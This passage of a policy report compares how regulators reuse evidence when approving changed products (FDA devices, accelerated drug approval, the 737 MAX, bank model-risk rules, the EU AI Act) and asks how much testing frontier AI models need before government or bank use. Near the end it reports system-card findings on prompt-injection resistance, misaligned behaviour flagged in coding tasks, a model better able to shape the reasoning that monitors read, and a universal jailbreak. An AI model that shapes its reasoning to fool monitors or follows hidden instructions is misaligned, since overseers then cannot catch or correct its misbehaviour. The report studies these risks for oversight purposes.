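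AI devices can differ greatly from the earlier devices they descend from. More than a third of those cleared between 2019 and 2021 descended from devices without any AI, according to *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023). In radiology, the AI's task also often changed from one device to the next.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied whether devices were more likely to be recalled if their predicates had been. They started with 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious kind of recall, for faults likely to cause serious harm or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44 percent) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own, which the rules allow. Devices that relied on such predicates were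 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as devices in a matched comparison group (95 percent confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

This doesn't prove that the bad predicate caused the later recall. Some kinds of device are more dangerous when they fail, whichever predicate the maker picks, and a company with poor quality control may have made both devices. Matching reduces these problems but can't remove them. The result is still a good reason to check a predecessor's record. If GPT-5.5 had leaked applicants' files, an official at the benefits agency would want to know that before accepting GPT-5.6 because it resembles GPT-5.5.

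Comparisons between approval routes are even easier to misread. Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 devices and found that 97 percent of the recalled ones had come through 510(k), but so had 99 percent of all the devices. When they allowed for this and for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the rate of Class I recalls. These higher rates are not evidence that clinical trials make devices dangerous, because the FDA requires premarket approval for the riskiest devices and often watches them more closely afterwards, so it is more likely to hear of their faults.

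Fewer than 1 percent of the 510(k) devices in that study had a Class I recall during the two to twelve years of follow-up, so comparison with a predicate seems to have worked fairly well for most simple devices.

### AI devices without clinical studies

An AI device can get 510(k) clearance without being tested on patients in live care. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reviewed the FDA's public records and found clinical performance studies for only about half of the AI devices. According to the records, no such study had been done for another quarter. Most of the studies used past data, and only 2 percent were randomized trials.

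In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices had a total of 182 recalls, mostly for diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and when the FDA cleared the device. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. But many of the AI devices were too new to have had a late recall, which by itself would raise the share of recalls that came early.

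Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. It is also possible that more hospitals use the larger companies' products, so more people notice the faults.

A more recent study makes the link with missing evidence look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903:

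| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference between the first two groups is threefold. After adjusting for other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no safety reports had a 3.7 percent chance of recall in its first year if it had a study and 4.9 percent if it didn't. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Hardware mattered more in their data, since devices that combined software with equipment were recalled far more often than software alone. A missing study is probably a warning sign, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

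Recalls also can't show whether a device helps anybody. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. They looked for trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some. A program that measures an organ on a scan may not need a survival trial. But a hospital that buys one of these devices usually can't tell from public evidence whether its patients will do better, which is one reason some hospitals run their own checks.

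An AI model at a benefits agency would have even less of a safety record. Device makers have to report serious incidents and the FDA publishes recalls, but no public register lists the families whose housing claims a model wrongly recommended rejecting. A 510(k) device's stated intended use must also match its predicate's. A general-purpose model has no such limit, so caseworkers may use it for tasks that no comparison covered.

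### Drugs approved on early signs

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening diseases, after patients pressed for more flexibility. The company shows that the drug improves a surrogate, an early measurement such as tumor shrinkage that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Doctors can then prescribe the drug while the company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real.

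Accelerated approval has greatly helped some patients, because a patient with months to live can't wait for a trial that takes years. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* credits the scheme with early access to pembrolizumab, now a standard treatment for melanoma and a common form of lung cancer, and to an important drug for one type of breast cancer.

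By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 accelerated approvals for cancer to regular ones, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. (Each approval covers one use of a drug, and a drug can have several.) A year later, 31 cancer uses had lost their accelerated approval, so conversions have outnumbered withdrawals by about three to one. Some confirmatory trials only measured another surrogate, so a conversion doesn't always mean that the drug was shown to help people live longer or better. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) found that 15 of the 66 cancer uses approved between 2009 and 2022, or 23 percent, were withdrawn because the drug was no better than standard care. Others were still unresolved, so the final share may be higher.

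Many confirmatory trials have run late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed the deadline for their trials, compared with 4 of 78 in China, which has a similar but newer scheme. The study also examined 23 withdrawn US approvals that had been based on single-arm trials, which have no comparison group. These approvals lasted five years on average, and one lasted ten. The drugs' tumor response rates had averaged 32 percent in the original trials, so they did shrink tumors in some patients.

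A company whose drug is already on sale has little reason to hurry a trial whose results might force the drug off the market. Confirmatory trials tended to finish soonest for the drugs with the greatest benefits and took longer for those with low benefit or safety concerns at the start. *Factors in Time to Full Approval* therefore advises patients and oncologists to treat a delay as a warning. An agency could apply the same rule to an AI provider that keeps postponing a promised test.

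Congress tightened the scheme in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the FDA has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug if the company delays the trial or the trial fails. Many of the 18 late trials probably belong to drugs approved before the reform, so they don't show that it failed. It will take years to find out whether it worked.

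Five years is far too long for a study of an AI model, because nobody would still be using the model when the study ended. A drug, by contrast, stays the same molecule throughout its trial. But a benefits agency can get results much faster than a cancer researcher, because it can check the model's recommendations against finished cases instead of waiting to see how long people live.

It also matters whether an approval expires by default. A drug with accelerated approval stays on the market until somebody acts to remove it, while OMB's temporary authorizations for cloud services normally end by themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances for AI medical devices should also lapse if the maker doesn't supply confirmatory data.

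### Changes approved in advance

The FDA's newest scheme covers software updates. A company applying to sell a device can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make later and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

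A plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, it doesn't permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exemption for changes that a provider defined in its original assessment, but the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

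The makers of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained its model under a plan that the FDA had authorized with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the plan's conditions. The new version had to reach the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The makers also had to check that the new version was no worse than the old one in any of the patient subgroups they compared.

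This is a good change test because the FDA agreed to the pass mark before anyone knew how the new model would score, and because the subgroup check can catch a decline that an average would hide. The test depends on a narrow task with a right answer. Applying the housing rules is such a task for the benefits agency, but a developer of a general-purpose model couldn't write one pass mark for everything its customers do.

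Few companies have used the option so far. Almarie and colleagues found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 had a plan, but the FDA's guidance was still new or unfinished at the time.

The closest case to a frontier model is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor sets the dosing rules, and the patient reports blood sugar and symptoms by text or voice. The FDA cleared the app through 510(k) in December 2025, together with a change plan. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), UpDoc's maker says its product uses large language models, and press coverage in 2024 named GPT-4 and several Google models. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, wasn't certain that the product UpDoc's maker announced in June 2026 was the one the FDA had cleared.

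The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc doesn't mention a language model. It sets out six categories of permitted change, which wouldn't cover a new one:

| Change to UpDoc | Does the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Raise the maximum insulin dose that a doctor can set | Yes |
| Add a newly approved insulin | Yes |
| Offer the app in Spanish or Mandarin | Yes |
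| Take readings from a new glucose monitor | Yes |
| Alter the core clinical decisions | No |
| Replace the language model behind the conversation | Not listed |

The plan requires every automated test to pass after a change. It also requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. A language model generally can't guarantee that, which is presumably why a separate part of the software calculates the dose. The remaining danger is that the model misrecognizes what a patient says and passes on the wrong blood sugar reading.

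UpDoc wouldn't automatically need the FDA's permission to swap its language model. The FDA's clearance letter (2025) requires a new application if a change outside the plan could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company makes that judgment first, much as a cloud provider categorizes its own changes under FedRAMP, but a company that wrongly skips an application is breaking the law.

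It is unclear whether UpDoc counts as a device built on a general-purpose model. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, the broader category that includes language models. The FDA may regard UpDoc's conversations as separate from the function it cleared, or the cleared version may work differently from the product the company advertises. If the spokesperson is right, no device built on a generative model has used a change plan, because none has been authorized.

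In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such models, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it stresses is not guidance or a proposed policy. One question is how to handle changes made by the model's developer rather than the device maker, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The device maker might then repeat its original tests on the changed product. Innolitics had earlier suggested running a test every night to detect when a cloud company changes its model without notice. The benefits agency could also run a nightly test.

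The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favors this trade, which would save its clients money. Under accelerated approval, companies were often slow to collect the evidence they had promised, which is a reason for caution. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on its paper.

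The paper also suggests a confidential file in which a model's developer could describe the model's training, known failures and update practices. Device makers could refer to this file without seeing trade secrets. It would work a little like a FedRAMP package for models, but it would not authorize the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Each device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe. Developers would take part voluntarily, and it isn't obvious why they would want to.

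### The Boeing 737 MAX

The first 737 flew in 1967. Boeing has since produced several generations of it, and the FAA approved the MAX in 2017 as another changed version. Under the rules for changed aircraft, the manufacturer generally has to bring the parts it changes, and the areas those changes affect, up to current standards, but much of the rest can stay under older ones. This lets manufacturers keep parts with decades of safe service and pilots move to the new version with little extra training.

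The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to push the nose down in those conditions. The FAA (2021) later listed safety problems with the aircraft, including that MCAS relied on a single sensor and could reset and issue its command repeatedly. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

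Aviation authorities around the world then grounded the MAX, and the FAA invited experts from nine other authorities and NASA to examine how it had approved the aircraft. Their panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in October 2019 as *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*. The panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents submitted to the FAA, Reuters reported. Boeing had changed MCAS during development without updating all of those documents. The FAA had received information about the system in fragments that went to separate groups of staff, so it was hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do.

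The panel recommended that regulators revise the rules for changed products so that each change is evaluated for its effect on the whole aircraft. This is directly relevant to tests that cover only what differs between two versions. MCAS was dangerous because of how it interacted with a sensor, the rest of the flight controls and pilots who knew little or nothing about it, even though it looked like a modest addition to a familiar airplane.

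Boeing also did much of the checking itself. The FAA has long delegated certification work to selected employees of the manufacturers, because it has too few specialists to do everything and the companies know their aircraft best. For the MAX, the panel found that the FAA's "limited involvement" and poor awareness of MCAS left it unable to properly assess what Boeing proposed to do, according to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX, and that there was evidence Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who were approving designs on the FAA's behalf. FedRAMP's assessors have a similar conflict of interest, although they work for a separate firm.

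Other countries relied on the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX. Under international agreements, aviation regulators usually accept much of the work of the authority where the manufacturer is based and do only limited checks of their own, so that each country doesn't have to certify every airliner from scratch. As a result, a weak review in the United States put passengers at risk in Indonesia and Ethiopia. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did. European and Canadian regulators no longer trusted the FAA's review enough to rely on it, and they insisted on reviewing the design themselves before they let the plane fly again. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the panel's report a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among the world's regulators.

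One disaster can't show how often this kind of approval fails. Manufacturers have had many aircraft certified as changed versions of older ones, with delegated checks and acceptance by foreign regulators, and commercial flying is still extremely safe. The comparison with AI is also loose, because MCAS was a distinct piece of software whose effects engineers could have traced in advance if somebody had examined all of it together. When a developer retrains a model, there may be no single part to trace.

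Crash investigators also have wreckage, flight recorders and a legal duty to find the cause. Even so, regulators grounded the MAX only after a second crash. If a new AI model started rejecting valid claims from families in shared tenancies, the benefits agency might never notice unless it regularly checked a sample of the rejections.

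## What can banks and hospitals reuse?

A bank or hospital that adopts a frontier model can usually reuse evidence about the security of the service and how the developer runs its business. It can reuse much less evidence about whether the model is good at the bank's or hospital's own task. Regulators hold the bank or hospital responsible for what it does with the model, even though it didn't build the model, can't inspect it and doesn't control the updates.

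### The rules for banks' models

American banks used to manage their models under guidance from 2011, usually called SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it. They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

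The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. An ordinary credit-scoring formula fits this definition, but the regulators exclude generative AI and agents in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving". The detailed guidance that banks have for formulas their staff can read line by line therefore does not formally cover frontier models, which nobody can read this way.

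Frontier models are still subject to supervision despite the exclusion. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply, and that the regulators planned to ask for comments on generative AI. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

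A bank could choose to apply the same principles to a frontier model. It would normally validate the model before first use by having competent and sufficiently independent people check how well it works and where it fails. If the business need is urgent, the bank may start using the model earlier, provided it considers the model's limitations and adds controls such as narrower use or closer monitoring. This is in effect a provisional approval, but the guidance sets no deadline for finishing validation.

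A bank that buys a model from a vendor still needs to have it validated, though an outside firm can do this. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold code and data. For a frontier model, validation has to rely mostly on the comparison with actual outcomes.

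The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners. "Super intelligence" is the administration's current name for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers generative models and agents and expressly includes credit decisions. It ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could do, not to how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can send payments may therefore need tighter controls than a frontier model that only drafts memos.

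The OCC's supervisory framework offers suggestions for a bank whose vendor has just replaced a model, but it creates no enforceable standards. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank "may" assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, and may adapt its validation to models that vendors update continuously. Adapting validation could mean running short tests after every update, or it could become an excuse for not testing at all.

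Banks may still feel obliged to follow it, because examiners ask about their use of AI. Regulators had begun to do so in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have since received their own questions, document lists and risk tiers.

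In Britain, by contrast, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued model-risk principles in 2023 that apply regardless of the technology. In an April 2026 letter to the finance minister, Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank officials, wrote that they intended to build on those principles during the year. They also passed on concerns about banks' growing use of other companies' models.

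The PRA had discussed the principles with 21 firms the previous October, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). Its slides for those meetings (Bank of England, 2025) warn that opaque AI models bring more uncertainty, and advise boards to decide before deployment how much of this risk they will accept. The Financial Conduct Authority, which protects consumers, has no new AI rules but indicated that it would publish examples of good and bad practice around the end of 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A British bank therefore knows that its frontier model is covered, but has little detail on what would count as enough testing.

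### What banks can get from vendors

US regulators let banks reuse other people's work. The Federal Reserve's 2023 *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* says a bank may consider independent audit reports and certificates, or investigate a vendor jointly with other banks. The bank must check that the evidence is relevant to the planned activity, and it remains responsible if the evidence is poor. Banks have no equivalent of the presumption that makes federal agencies accept a FedRAMP assessment.

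If a vendor won't supply what the bank needs, the bank can look for other information, add its own controls or choose a different vendor, though the last option is often unrealistic for frontier models. *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), written by the Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups after a meeting of banks, technology companies and regulators, says that banks can't credibly threaten to leave a dominant AI provider. Large vendors may refuse to share test results or performance data, and even a cooperative AI developer may be unable to explain its model in the way examiners expect.

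The groups want examiners to stop criticizing banks for lacking information that no vendor will provide, and to ask instead whether a bank can detect a failing system, isolate it and switch to another provider or to manual work. These "circuit breakers" are worth having, and extensive validation documents can't replace them. But they work only after someone notices a failure. If a model wrongly refuses loans to creditworthy people, those people borrow elsewhere or go without, and the bank may not notice the mistake.

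Excusing banks from collecting the evidence would also give vendors less reason to produce it. Some banks told the Consumer Bankers Association that detailed guidance helps them in negotiations with vendors, because they can point to the passage that requires a document. One participant said changes such as the exclusion of generative AI from the model-risk guidance could hurt banks' oversight of vendors.

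The groups' best idea is a "common app", a single set of vendor information that regulators would recognize as meeting the basic documentation requirements. Each bank could then focus on the questions specific to its own use. FedRAMP relies on much the same logic, and the common app could fail in the same way if nobody reads the information vendors submit.

Regulators could also examine AI developers under the Bank Service Company Act, which lets them examine companies that provide services to banks. It isn't clear which AI vendors the law covers, and examiners are short of time. The groups don't recommend relying on it yet. But more than 4,000 banking organizations have to manage vendor risk, and only a handful of companies make frontier models, so a few good examinations could replace many questionnaires.

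### Medical devices and general assistants

What a hospital can reuse depends on whether the product is a medical device. If a company sells software to detect strokes on brain scans, the FDA reviews it for that purpose, and the hospital can reuse that review. The hospital still has to check whether the software works on its own scanners and patients, particularly since many AI devices reach the market without a clinical study.

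A general assistant that drafts letters or summarizes records usually isn't a medical device, because its maker doesn't sell it for diagnosis or treatment. A 2016 law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis of the advice for themselves. If a doctor asks a general assistant about a drug dose, the FDA doesn't supervise that decision, because it regulates products, not the practice of medicine. No regulator will have checked the answer, so the hospital has to decide which uses to allow and test them itself.

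US privacy law requires a vendor that handles patient records for a hospital to sign a contract to protect them, but the contract doesn't cover whether the model's summaries are right. The Department of Health and Human Services doesn't recognize private certificates of compliance with its security rule. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance in September 2025 that encourages hospitals to validate AI tools locally and monitor them.

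Local tests can produce very different results from a vendor's. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported that a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of the patients who developed the condition in a test on about 38,000 hospital stays. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.63, while its developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The alarm was a conventional predictive model with one narrow task, so a hospital has even less reason to trust a vendor's average for a general assistant.

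Many hospitals don't run such tests. In a 2023 national survey, about 61 percent of the US hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on the hospital's own data, and 44 percent had checked for bias. Checking a general assistant takes more work, because a clinician has to read each record to see whether the summary left out an allergy. A hospital could start with a few hundred old records and not use the assistant for prescribing until it had the results.

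### The EU's chain of evidence

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The documentation has to describe the model's intended tasks, structure, inputs and outputs, how to integrate it, and what kind of data the developer used. It should be good enough for the customer to understand the model's abilities and limits.

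The minimum information that the Act requires developers to give customers doesn't include test results. Developers of the most advanced models must record their evaluations for regulators, who can demand to see them. A bank could argue that it needs test results to understand a model's limits, but asking for them in the contract would be easier. For high-risk systems, the Act requires suppliers to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs.

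An AI system that judges whether a person is creditworthy is high-risk. If a bank buys a finished lending system, the seller is its provider and has most of the duties, but if the bank turns a general assistant into a lending tool, the bank becomes the provider. A hospital that set up a general assistant to sort emergency patients would also become the provider.

The provider has to manage the system's risks, keep logs, arrange human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure enough for its purpose. For lending systems, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the result. A bank can meet part of the quality management requirement through the governance rules it already follows. The bank also has to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it.

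These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as lending, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Until then, developers have to supply documents for an assessment that their customers don't yet have to do. Systems already in use by the deadline are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. The Act doesn't settle whether a bank would lose this exemption by replacing the model.

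### Which certificates travel?

The best-known AI certificate is based on the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. An outside auditor checks that an organization has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits for its AI work. The auditor doesn't measure how a particular model performs, so a developer can keep its certificate while releasing a model that misreads bank statements. A certified organization isn't presumed to comply with the AI Act, and US bank regulators treat certificates as something to consider, not as a replacement for a bank's own judgment.

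Security audit reports, such as the SOC 2 reports that FedRAMP accepts for Class A, are easier to reuse. European banks can use these reports and share audits with one another, but for critical services EU rules do not let them rely only on outside certificates and reports over time. The banks also need contractual rights to inspect the vendor. Some participants in the Consumer Bankers Association meeting considered the EU's rules too prescriptive, especially for subcontractors.

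A system card, which reports the developer's own test results, can help a bank decide which weaknesses to look for, such as a tendency to follow hidden instructions. But the developer chooses what to publish, and bank regulators don't accept a system card as validation.

Mutual recognition agreements are the strongest form of reuse, because governments commit to accepting work done abroad. The FDA and EU regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can use a single audit of a manufacturer, and the FDA accepts it in place of a routine inspection. These schemes assess how a factory or company works and don't approve individual products. There is no known comparable agreement for tests of frontier models.

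The AI Act allows for future agreements under which foreign bodies could do assessments that the Act assigns to outside assessors. These agreements would help some makers of medical devices, but they wouldn't help a bank with a lending system, because the bank does that assessment itself.

### A bank that lends with a frontier model

Suppose a bank wants a frontier model to read applications for personal loans, along with payslips and bank statements, and recommend whether to lend. The vendor sends a folder of certificates and reports, and the bank sorts them:

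| Evidence | Can the bank reuse it? | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of the cloud service | Reusable, if it is recent and covers this service | Secure the bank's own accounts and settings |
| Developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Partly reusable | Test the model, which the certificate doesn't cover |
| System card | Partly reusable | Confirm the version and test weaknesses that matter in lending |
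| Documentation under the AI Act | Partly reusable | Obtain or produce test results |
| Another bank's validation | Partly reusable | Copy the method, but run it on this bank's applicants |
| The bank's tests of the previous model | Partly reusable | Keep the test cases and run them again |
| Accuracy on the bank's own applications | Needed afresh | Compare recommendations with repayment records |
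| Equal treatment of applicants | Needed afresh | Compare results across groups |
| Reasons for refusals | Needed afresh | Check that the stated reasons are the real ones |
| Plan for switching the model off | Needed afresh | Rehearse a return to manual decisions |

Testing accuracy is harder for a bank than for the benefits agency, because a bank only knows whether the people it lent to repaid. If the model recommends lending to somebody the bank refused in 2023, nobody can know whether that person would have repaid. The model may also have learned from its training text that a large employer closed after the loans were made, in which case a test on those loans would overstate how well it predicts new defaults.

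Unequal treatment is easy to miss in a small test. Suppose the bank tests the model on 2,000 applications, 200 of them from one minority group, and the model approves about 60 percent overall. The margin of error on the difference in approval rates would be about seven percentage points, so a real gap of five points could go unnoticed. Any gap the bank did find might also reflect differences in income or debt. A simpler check is to run each application twice, changing only the applicant's name, and see whether the recommendation changes. This can catch direct discrimination but would miss a model that treats, say, a postcode as a sign of risk.

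US law also entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons. A frontier model will readily write a plausible reason, but that reason may not be what drove its recommendation. The bank could test this by correcting the supposed problem in the application, perhaps by raising the stated income, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

The bank could make all of this easier by using the model only to copy figures from the payslips and statements, and having a conventional scoring formula make the recommendation. The formula would fall under the April 2026 guidance, the reasons for its recommendations would be traceable, and most of its validation would still hold if the model changed. After each update, the bank would mainly need to check that the new model still reads the documents correctly, which it could do in days with a set of old files. The bank would lose any extra insight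 the model might have provided into the applicant's finances, but it has no quick way to show that this insight is real.

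## When is faster approval worth less testing?

Faster approval is worth less testing when the benefit of getting a model sooner is larger than the harm the skipped tests would have prevented. Both are hard to measure. The benefit depends on what staff would otherwise be using, so a benefits agency with no AI loses more by waiting than one whose caseworkers already have the previous model.

### The case for speed

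While approval is delayed, the public goes without whatever good the model would have done. In New Zealand, the number of AI uses in government more than doubled for the second year in a row, according to the government site Digital.govt.nz, and agencies reported a range of benefits. These are the agencies' own reports, so they are weak evidence of how large the benefits are. But if a model could halve a family's wait for housing benefit, each week of review would hurt families, and nobody would record that harm in an incident report.

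Defense Secretary Hegseth applies this argument to the military. According to Air University, an Air Force school, he told staff that the Pentagon now treats barriers to testing, contracting and authority to operate as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

Waiting can also keep an agency on a less safe model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the average success rate in resisting instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so attacks succeeded about 18 times less often. An agency that uses a model to read letters from the public would want that improvement soon, although OpenAI trains its models against a similar automated attacker, so the result may overstate Astra's resistance. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and flagged seriously misaligned behavior in 34 of them with Astra, compared with 73 with GPT-5.6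 Sol. However, Astra was also better at controlling how it writes its reasoning, which is worrying because monitors read the reasoning to catch misbehavior. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol.

If approval takes too long, staff may turn to unapproved tools. In a Gallup survey, 43 percent of US public-sector employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 17 percent in mid-2023 (Makridis, *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*). Thomson Reuters found that about 27 percent of government professionals admit to using AI tools their organization hasn't approved. In Canada, half of the public servants who use AI at work rely on publicly available tools, according to KPMG (2025). A caseworker who pastes a bank statement into a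 personal chatbot account bypasses the agency's safeguards. This risk is a good reason to approve at least one decent model quickly, but it doesn't show that staff need each new model within weeks.

Network defenders have a better claim to the newest model because attackers may soon have something similar. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that CISA, the agency that helps protect US infrastructure, had no access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026. OpenAI argued for broad access to GPT-5.6 because its tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. But when OpenAI launched Astra, it acknowledged that such abilities also make weaknesses easier to exploit, and it initially blocked the more advanced security tasks.

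Some reviews also take time without producing useful evidence. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, supports government testing but warned that it must not become "a bottleneck or a checkbox exercise", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

### The case for depth

Some harms can't be undone. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting before release because a dangerous model could help somebody build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Sexton concedes that such catastrophes are still theoretical. At the benefits agency, the irreversible harms are smaller but easier to imagine. The agency can pay a wrongly rejected family what it owes them, but it can't undo an eviction or retrieve bank statements that a stranger has copied.

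Testers also need time to check that the problems they find have been fixed. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that other outside testers confirmed the fix, but Transformer reported that the institute couldn't properly test the final version. The fix may well have worked, but Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

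A flaw in a widely used model can cause the same mistake in many places at once. Caseworkers misread the rules too, but they make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch them. If forty agencies use one model that misreads shared tenancies, an applicant may get the same wrong answer from all of them. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks and other organizations that use it, so the consequences of poor testing reach far beyond the developers.

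A model also becomes hard to withdraw once organizations depend on it, as the Pentagon's slow move away from Anthropic's models showed. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on "AI deployment velocity", and a critic writing for Inkstick objected that the strategy measures success by how quickly AI is adopted rather than how reliable it is. Managers judged by adoption have a reason to roll out a tool before anyone knows how well it works.

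### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation can show how these arguments trade off. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose the agency loses 1 unit of benefit for each week it goes without the new model. The model has a 5 percent chance of having a serious flaw, and the agency would lose 400 units if it started using the model without finding that flaw. Testing for t weeks finds a share 1 − e^(−t/4) of such flaws, so one week finds 22 percent of them and four weeks find 63 percent.

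Without testing, the expected harm is 0.05 × 400 = 20 units. After t weeks of testing, 20 × e^(−t/4) units remain, so the total expected cost is:

t + 20 × e^(−t/4)

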